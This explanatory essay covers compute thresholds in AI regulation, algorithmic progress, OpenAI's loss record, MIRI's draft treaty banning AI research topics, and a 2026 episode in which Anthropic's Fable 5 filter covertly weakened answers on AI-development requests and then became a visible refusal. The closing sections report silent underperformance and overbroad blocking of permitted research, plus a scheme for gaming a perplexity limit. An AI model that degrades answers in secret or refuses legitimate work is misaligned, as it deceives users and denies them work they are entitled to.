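None of these rules forbids training a model. Some proposed international agreements would forbid training above a set amount of computation, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists proposed limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

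The executive order set its threshold for biology at a thousandth of the general one, which shows that its drafters considered the same amount of computation more worrying in biology. The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above 10²⁵ operations lacks the dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that has them.

The Commission published separate guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt, which excludes a large weather model. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's law applies only to a developer that has itself used, or plans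 to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither rule covers a start-up that adjusts a frontier model for dentists.

These thresholds work very well for avoiding restrictions on ordinary computing. Writing a compiler, synchronising machines, designing a processor, looking for security flaws and inventing an optimiser don't involve training runs anywhere near these sizes, so all five test projects would remain lawful even if the thresholds were bans.

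### What the count leaves out

These limits leave large gaps because a count of operations doesn't measure how well the developer uses them. Switching to the Muon optimiser roughly doubled efficiency in Moonshot AI's tests, which has much the same effect as doubling every threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the European threshold, although the model performed close to the best closed models of late 2024 in DeepSeek's own tests.

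Later training can add much capability with little computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Some laboratories now use far more than that for reinforcement learning, but it can also take little. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, took about 147,000 GPU hours, or 5% of what V3 had taken. If another company had done the same work on V3, the computation would have been far below the European test's threshold of one third.

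Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two of OpenAI's frontier models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which reasons before it answers. Both predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Distillation leaves an even bigger gap in these limits, because most of the computation went into training the stronger model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. Producing 10 billion tokens of examples with Llama 3 405B would therefore take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them would add only about 5 × 10²⁰. Training Llama 3 405B took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model won't match the larger one, but it can learn some of its skills with about a five-thousandth of the computation.

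Limits on training compute do not count computation at the time of use, known as inference. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem on 5% of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This takes 100 times as much inference compute as one attempt, but the training compute is unchanged. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and repeated attempts help much less when nobody can check the answers. Neither the European Act nor the American order addresses inference.

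One remedy is to count inference compute as well as training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding the logarithms of the two, with a weight on each. If the weights were equal, a developer who cut training compute tenfold and raised inference compute tenfold would get the same score. The formula accounts for this substitution better than a simple limit on training compute does, but a regulator applying it before training would have to guess how much inference customers would buy.

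### How fast a threshold erodes

The standard estimate of how quickly algorithms improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for more than 200 language models, from 2012 to 2023, on standard tests of text prediction. They fitted an equation in which error falls as the model and its training data grow, and in which the same model size and amount of data give a lower error each year. By this equation, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. They credited the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold gain, equivalent to almost two years of progress at that rate.

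If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, after four years. Today's run would take a month on 1,000 H100s operating at 40% of their theoretical speed. The smaller run would take about six weeks on a single server with eight H100s at the same speed, which many university departments could manage.

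A limit that never changes covers the wrong models more often as time passes. If the law still set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP in four years, a developer could stay just under it and build a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train now, so the law would not cover some of the models its drafters feared. Chips would also be cheaper, so many more businesses could afford a run above the limit, and the law would cover some models that were by then unremarkable.

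The rate is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the figure after four years could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10²¹ to 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. Their method also assumes that an innovation helps small and large models about equally, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the transformer helps large models far more.

Newer estimates include both lower and higher rates. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports separate gains over six years of 12 times from data and 3.7 times from methods. If these can be multiplied, the total is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who can see unpublished methods, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year.

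| Estimate | Gain per year | What a 10²⁴ FLOP capability needs after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models and public methods | 1.9 times | 8 × 10²² |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

If a legislature chose the lowest of these rates and was wrong, its threshold would be about 20 times too high within four years.

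### OpenAI's pretraining record

Outsiders had very little data on frontier models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It reports the log-perplexity, which is the same as the pretraining loss, of models going back to GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative logarithm. Log-perplexity is the average of this value over many words (strictly, tokens), and lower is better. OpenAI used a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

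GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40%. At around 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began to produce a run of original results on open problems in mathematics. These differences look tiny compared with the gains in ability that came with them, which is one reason it is hard to pick a limit in advance.

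METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then fitted a trend to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

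OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and loss also falls when a developer spends more on computation, so the new slope doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Without that chart, nobody outside the company can convert the new slope into a rate at which thresholds erode.

The old slope may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once while also using more computing power. If so, the sharp bend in METR's chart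 is mostly one company catching up. That explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden change in the pace of research, though AI's growing share of that research could produce a similar bend. Either way, capability at a leading laboratory did not improve at a steady rate that a legislature could have written into a schedule.

Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model averages 0.9 per token on a file of 300 tokens, for a total of 270. If a new method divides the file into 250 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total stays at 270 but the average rises to 1.08. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart could hide some progress in 2024, but a change that year would not explain a steep fall in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes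 about AI risk, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small.

Broader capability indices show no such break. On 5 December, METR hypothesised that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, and loss doesn't measure that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises this explanation.

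### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for keeping thresholds based on training compute. They argue that training compute is easy to measure, that developers know it before training and outsiders can check it, and that it tracks capability well enough to identify models that need closer examination. They would use the threshold only to select models for testing, and regulators should base any further requirements on the test results.

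Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, was much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called fixed thresholds shortsighted and wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year. By the rule of thumb, training the smaller model took about a fifth as much computation.

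Hooker's example shows that a threshold can rank two models wrongly. This is a serious objection if the threshold alone decides what is legal, but a weaker one if the threshold only selects models for further review. Falcon 180B took under 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so neither model would have reached the European threshold, and the largest training runs of any given year still tend to produce the most capable pretrained models. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore suits the European Act, in which the number only creates a presumption. It is much weaker support for a ban above a certain number of operations, because a ban has no second stage at which a regulator could correct a mistake.

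A threshold used as a filter also needs updating. The Commission can amend the European threshold without a new Act, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to its definitions every year. Whether the number should go up or down depends on what lawmakers want to cover. If they worry about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, they have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and within a few years it will cover university departments. If they only want to watch the most advanced models, they have to raise it. Hooker favours the second approach, with thresholds set relative to other models of the time and combined with other signs of risk.

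Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on inference. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms the paper surveys already have some commercial technology behind them, though none would be adequate against a government determined to cheat. Inference controls would also affect far more people than training thresholds do. A cloud company can vet the few customers who book thousands of chips for months, but inference involves millions of small requests, many sent by programs, and checking them means looking at what people ask. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses and their effects. That makes sense for hiring or lending, but it offers little to someone who wants to stop a model from being built, because nobody is using the model at that stage.

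### Limiting loss instead

Pachocki published OpenAI's record partly to propose a different measure. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. A better optimiser would let a developer reach such a limit with less computation, but not pass it. Developers can measure loss during a run and stop before reaching the limit. Like a computation threshold, the rule would not restrict compilers, networks or chips.

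Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

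*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how to cheat such a limit. A very capable model could assign zero probability to the letter Z. Its measured perplexity would then be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would satisfy every limit. An auditor would spot that at once, but a company might train for a slightly different goal than predicting the next token, or add data that makes the score worse, and it could be unclear whether that was cheating. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to check for hidden capabilities.

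The three forecasters also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They expect that under a loss limit, laboratories would keep improving their algorithms without using the improvements in a bigger run. If someone stole those improvements, or one company broke the agreement, progress could jump most of the way back to its old trend.

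Even so, they support the proposal, since a delay is worthwhile unless the later burst does enough harm to outweigh the time gained. They would support it much more strongly if it also limited algorithmic progress in pretraining. That would require restricting research itself, including experiments as small as the first ones with Muon.

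## Draft bans on AI research topics, 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants governments to restrict small research experiments as well as large training runs. Its researchers expect a catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. In 2025 they drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

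### Why MIRI would restrict research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a limit on computation alone would fail. They start from the estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The number of chips that governments can safely leave unmonitored would shrink at the same rate.

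The MIRI researchers' draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. If 16 were safe on the first day, the safe number would be about 5 after a year, fewer than 2 after two years, and about 0.2 after four years, which is less than one RTX 4090 gaming card. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which the researchers doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway.

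They also worry that another innovation as large as the transformer, which alone gave about two years' worth of average progress, could arrive with little warning. A different kind of AI might need far fewer chips than today's methods, in which case limits on chips would hardly matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise concludes that better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

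There is good evidence that much of this research needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers produced about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than 8 H100s. The draft agreement would let anyone run the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring.

The argument is weaker over a few years than over decades. As Scher notes, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which are worth using. The threefold rate also comes from a period when laboratories had more and more chips for such tests. Under a cap, progress would probably be slower and the limit would last longer than the simple calculation implies. But a December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggested that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computation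 needed to match what others have already achieved, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the safe number would fall below one gaming card within a year.

### The limits on training and chips

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the code and data. Anyone could do smaller runs without approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect, because many of these models are public and nobody can withdraw them.

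These limits are low. The larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the Swiss project would have been illegal. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would just reach the level that needs approval.

The cap on unmonitored chips is meant to slow illegal training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone with a larger group of chips would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The draft measures chips by total processing performance, as the export rules do, and gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a group over the limit.

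Under the treaty, the supercomputers Alps and Frontier would be monitored even if they ran only weather and climate models. The MIRI researchers accept this because they see no clear line between AI chips and other chips. The forecasts could continue, but the operators would have to convince inspectors that the machines weren't doing forbidden training. An earlier version of the treaty would also have let inspectors restrict memory bandwidth or numerical precision to distinguish permitted from prohibited work, and weather models depend on both.

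Under the draft, if someone develops AI without authorisation and breaks the training limits, the parties will presume that the aim was superintelligence. The developer then can't excuse the project as only a general scientific tool. This presumption doesn't solve the problem of intent for research, which usually involves no large training run.

### Two versions of the research article

MIRI's president and its founder wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for such a treaty. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. Article VIII restricts research in both this draft and the MIRI report, but the wording differs a great deal.

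The website text came first. A copy of *Article XII* from the If Anyone Builds It website, stored on 17 September 2025, already refers to violations of Article VIII, while MIRI dates its report to 18 November. The stored page doesn't show how Article VIII read in September, but the report still defines "methods used to create frontier models", apparently a leftover from the website version. The website's research article depends on that phrase, and the report's research article no longer uses it.

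| Subject | Website text | November report |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Research that meets any condition on the list | Only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Training methods | Any improvement in capabilities or in the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" | Methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut the computing needed |
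| Distributed training | All methods, and any training method optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored sites, or that are optimised to evade the limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that meets the general test |
| Chips | Better or more efficient AI chips, and advances in making them | The same |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Permitted and encouraged, unless the work advances general capabilities |

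Both versions call the covered work Restricted Research, but not all of it would be illegal. An international body would sort it into Controlled Research, which could continue under monitoring, and Banned Research, which the report calls "prohibited". Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Neither version states which topics would go into which category, so the effect on most researchers would depend on the body's later decisions.

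The report's article is much narrower than the website's, but according to the report's notes, the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". That phrase omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically". An official who used the notes to interpret the article could restore much of the older version's breadth.

### The five test projects

The two versions give different results for most of the test projects. The table separates two kinds of optimisation algorithm because the texts treat them differently.

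| Project | Website text | November report |
|---|---|---|
| An optimiser for neural networks, such as Muon | Covered | Depends on "dramatically" |
| A faster algorithm for linear programming | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| A compiler for faster matrix code | Covered if frontier developers train with it | Probably not covered |
| A library that synchronises thousands of machines | Covered if it improves AI training | Not covered unless it helps people train outside monitored sites |
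| A processor with more memory bandwidth | Covered if it counts as an AI chip | Covered on the same condition, unless the general test excludes it |
| A tool that finds security flaws | Not covered until someone uses it to make training data | Probably not covered, unless it threatens monitoring |

Muon, an optimisation algorithm, clearly falls under the website treaty's definition of frontier methods, which names optimisers. A version that improved training by only 1% would too. Under the report's definition, Muon is a method for training general-purpose and other systems, so coverage depends on whether halving the computation counts as a dramatic reduction.

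The new algorithm for linear programming is not a way to train language models, so the website's clause on training methods shouldn't apply. It is less clear whether the clause on other kinds of AI does, because both drafts define AI to include systems that perform tasks requiring "planning", and an airline's crew-scheduling program arguably does that. A mathematician working on such programs could reasonably ask whether the work counts as research into AI beyond machine learning. The answer would hardly matter under the report, since a better crew schedule doesn't bring superintelligence closer.

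Compilers aren't on the website's list of frontier methods, but the list is open-ended. Google uses XLA to train models, so a faster XLA would improve the efficiency of AI development even if the person who improved it wanted to simulate fluids. A compiler used only to run finished models is harder to classify, because the restriction mentions the efficiency of "deployment, or use", but the definition leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters. In practice, a compiler is usually used for both training and running models.

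The report would probably leave the compiler alone, since a 10% saving, as in the earlier example of faster kernels, is hardly dramatic.

The website text covers distributed training methods without qualification, although every large model needs them, and it names parallelism strategies as frontier methods. The Apertus engineers' fix to libfabric, the network library, would probably count as an improvement in the efficiency of AI development. The same fix made by a weather service would have had the same effect on AI, and the clause applies regardless of who makes an improvement or why.

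The report's version fits its purpose better because it covers distributed training that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they lost no time to communication. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make such training more practical, so the report would restrict them. The clause would normally not cover a library that needs a very fast network inside one building.

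Neither version protects the processor well. Both restrict the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips", however small the improvement. They define AI chips to include GPUs and, potentially, repurposable hardware designed for other uses. The restriction would therefore cover a GPU with faster memory even if it were designed for weather forecasting.

The report permits AI research for climate modelling, but a new chip isn't an AI application. Its designers would have to argue under the general test that it wouldn't materially advance superintelligence. According to the notes, more efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide, which suggests that the designers would lose. The clause on making chips is broader still, because an advance in manufacturing can improve both phone processors and AI accelerators.

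An ordinary security tool for finding flaws is not a frontier method. But the website's definition includes "data generation", so the tool could become part of a frontier method if a laboratory used it to produce training tasks, and its author might never know. The report would probably treat the tool as a specific application.

The report's general test also covers research that would undermine verification, which creates a less obvious difficulty. The MIRI researchers expect current chip-monitoring technology to have security flaws. The same tool for finding those flaws could help an inspector fix the monitoring or help a chip owner defeat it.

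### Significantly, dramatically, general-purpose

The report's Article II defines twenty terms, but not "significantly", "dramatically" or "general-purpose". Those words decide most of the software cases.

A numerical threshold would make "dramatically" more precise. If the threshold were a fivefold reduction in computation, the transformer's 7.2-fold gain would exceed it, but Muon's twofold gain would not. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would also fall below it. But ten improvements of 1.25 times each, all lawful, would together give a gain of more than nine times if they could be combined. A threshold high enough to protect ordinary engineering would therefore miss much of the gradual progress that MIRI wants to stop.

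The size of a gain is also hard to know in advance. Muon's first tests were on small models, and the evidence that it could halve the compute needed to train a large language model came later. Under the report's wording, an official would have had to predict that result or wait until the method was public.

The term "general-purpose" is no easier to apply beforehand. The exemption for specific applications would probably have protected the transformer, which was first developed for machine translation, unless someone had foreseen that it would advance general capabilities. This is a serious weakness because the transformer is the MIRI researchers' main example of a dangerous jump.

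The website text covers almost everything, so applying it doesn't require these predictions. It would have stopped the transformer and Muon, along with much harmless work. The report protects more of that work, but only by relying on forecasts that are often impossible to make when a researcher needs an answer.

### How the draft handles doubtful cases

MIRI's report proposes that an institution decide cases the wording leaves unclear. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division of the proposed Coalition Technical Body whether a project was restricted. The division could also reinterpret or change the categories. The closest model is how US officials decide what counts as a nuclear secret.

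If a delay would create a security risk, the head of the body could change the boundary immediately for up to thirty days. In the website version, a majority of a fifteen-member council could keep the change in place after that. In the report, this decision belongs to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which could veto it. Changing the boundary this quickly would be useful after an unexpected discovery, but a university might have to stop a lawful project the day after starting it.

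Some people would make restricted discoveries by accident. For example, an engineer trying to speed up a medical model might find a much better way to train any model. Each country would need secure ways to report and contain such discoveries. The draft doesn't specify whether the engineer could keep using the method on the medical model. Countries would set penalties for deliberate violations in proportion to the offence. A footnote on the website raises the possibility of treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity.

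Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields, and governments could monitor their employment. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* also lists monitoring their whereabouts, which the report leaves out. Both versions allow full-time auditors inside organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". A company that makes compilers could therefore be assigned a full-time auditor because its lawful work resembled restricted research.

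Unlike the website version, the report includes a list of approved AI techniques. A training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the list. This is easier to apply than a ban on dramatic improvements, since an inspector only has to check whether each method is listed. But it also excludes new methods by default, so a hospital with a new and harmless method would have to wait for approval before using it in a run of that size. Smaller runs could use unlisted methods, but the article on research would still apply to whoever invented them.

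Scher's 2026 paper suggests that an AI system could review code at organisations of concern. Its sample finding is that some code "implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". This is close to the old website standard because the finding does not include the size of the improvement. A reviewer can recognise novelty by reading code, but measuring a gain usually takes experiments. Automated enforcement might therefore make the rule much wider in practice than the report's narrow wording.

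### How many people the ban would reach

The MIRI researchers think verification is feasible partly because few people can push frontier AI forward. They added up the contributors named on six major models to get 2,708, and estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A few hundred of these may be critical. Scher (2025) gave an earlier, lower estimate of 1,000 or 2,000 people in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk.

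About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to frontier research.

These figures help an inspector decide whom to watch, but a ban would bind everyone else too. Muon, for example, came out of a public contest, so the 5,000 company employees are the wrong group for judging the effects of a ban on efficiency work. The website version would reach anyone in the largest group who improved a common training method, even slightly. The report's version would in principle reach only people who make dramatic improvements, but nobody can reliably identify them beforehand, so a cautious university might apply the rule to everyone who goes to the conferences. The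 chip clauses would also affect many of the million hardware employees.

Most people subject to a research ban would probably obey it. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The guess is plausible for companies that need investors and large data centres. However, fear of punishment would also discourage people from doing lawful work similar to the banned research.

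### Effects outside AI, and the changes of 2026

Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", while accepting that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within AI. The report's wording partly supports this hope for software, since a compiler or network library would usually remain lawful if officials took the word "dramatically" seriously. The hope is hard to reconcile with the text on hardware, because a freeze on better GPUs would affect games, films and scientific simulation, and a freeze on manufacturing advances would affect almost every electronics company.

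In an online discussion, a sympathetic reader summed up the article as setting up a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and then bans it. The reader worried that a committee under pressure to restrict less could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. A MIRI team member replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

The reader offered some rough alternatives. One could require a developer to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and broad tasks such as predicting text would not qualify. Another would ban a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there. That rule would have covered the transformer, but only after someone had tried it on other tasks. The same rule would work badly for shared tools, because a good compiler or network library is supposed to work in every field.

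MIRI's 2026 publications left the wording unsettled. Its *Summary*, from May, repeats the November clause on training methods, including "significantly" and "dramatically". The report itself appeared in conference proceedings in July with the same abstract (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Scher's June paper concentrates on verification and leaves others to decide which research to forbid. It is more tentative about hardware, listing chip design as something an agreement would "potentially" restrict, and it warns that badly implemented restrictions could damage research that was meant to stay unrestricted.

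The paper lists 28 ways to verify a ban, including sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. Chip-design software companies could check who uses their tools, and researchers could register their plans in advance, though Scher acknowledges that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem most useful against secret projects. Laboratories hidden in small data centres would remain the hardest to find.

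The head-counts matter less as AI systems take over more of the research. An inspector can interview a human scientist, but anyone can copy an AI model and run it on chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher therefore proposes checking what people ask models to do and what the models produce. Companies already screen requests for other dangerous uses, and Scher expects they could add AI research fairly easily. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every relevant chip would be much harder.

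## A company's filter on AI development requests, June to December 2026

In June 2026, the month of Scher's paper, Anthropic began screening requests for help with AI development. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for the general public at that point. Fable 5 had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations because it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable 5 differed mainly in having extra classifiers, which are automatic checks that sort requests into categories such as allowed and blocked.

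Anthropic's launch post listed three areas that these classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any flagged request, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The post left out a fourth area, AI development. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* pointed out.

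### The silent safeguard

The fourth safeguard applied to "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). The original passage, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, listed as examples "building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design". A pretraining pipeline prepares data and feeds it to the training program.

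Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, quoted more of Anthropic's reasoning in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", although elsewhere in the system card it reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wrote that enforcing the ban with a filter "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

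Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic named three ways to do this:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone.

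Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because of this concentration, some customers would have much more than 0.03% of their requests affected. If the affected organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, the safeguard would weaken roughly 30% of the answers they received. If they sent a hundred times as many, the share would be about 0.3%.

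### The objections

Critics doubted that a classifier could recognise frontier work. mkotlikov complained that data loaders and gradient exchange carry no "scale tag", which applies to two of Anthropic's three examples. The settings would reveal more about scale, but people often ask for help with one function at a time.

Safety researchers had the same problem because they use many of the same tools as frontier developers, for example to study how a model represents ideas internally or to test whether different training data makes a model safer. They couldn't tell whether Anthropic would count their work as frontier development, and they couldn't find out by trying because the safeguard worked without notifying users. Some hesitated to use Fable at all. Lambert wrote that he could not trust it for building models, which was his job, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier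 as it had for biology.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, argued that the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated, because Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed instead barring the leading laboratory from using its own top model for such work and letting everyone else use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This rule would be much easier to apply than a topic filter because it depends on who does the work. But it wouldn't address Anthropic's stated fear that less careful developers would catch up.

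Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". He wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, predicted that Fable would become "a bit dumb" when asked for help with the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic's wording did not cover medical AI, so this would have been a classifier error, but a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not have ruled out such an error.

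### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, telling reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. From that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as security and biology requests already did. Programs using the model through Anthropic's API would get a refusal with a reason. The refusal that Anthropic later documented for developers includes a category label, "frontier_llm".

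The company kept the restriction itself and gave another reason for it. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies had an advantage in chips and the optimised software that runs on them. Anthropic did not want Claude to erode this advantage, for example by "optimizing chips developed by those adversaries".

Each of Anthropic's reasons would suit a different filter. A filter against unsafe development should cover any laboratory with poor safeguards, including American ones. A filter against competition should cover careful rivals as well as careless ones. A filter for national security could ignore most American researchers and concentrate on foreign chips and companies. The system card's examples describe the work by topic, without distinguishing between these groups.

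Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, kept the three examples but described a visible switch to an Opus model. Anthropic originally wrote that the safeguard "will not affect the vast majority of coding work". The revised version said that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research", which is less definite and is about AI research rather than coding. Anthropic also removed the 0.03% estimate from this section. That estimate was for the silent safeguard, which lasted about two days, and there is no public estimate for the visible one that replaced it. Anthropic warned customers to expect more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the filter flags, but did not say how many.

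The Wassenaar countries took four years to add exceptions to their definition of intrusion software, while Anthropic rewrote its rule in two days. Anthropic didn't need a vote or agreement among governments, so it could also widen the rule just as quickly.

In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Lambert also credited the company with acting quickly but felt it had not repaired the loss of trust.

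### What 0.03% could mean

As mkotlikov noted, the 0.03% estimate measured how often the safeguard would act, not how often it would be wrong. These rates can differ greatly when the work a filter looks for is rare. The numbers in the following example are invented.

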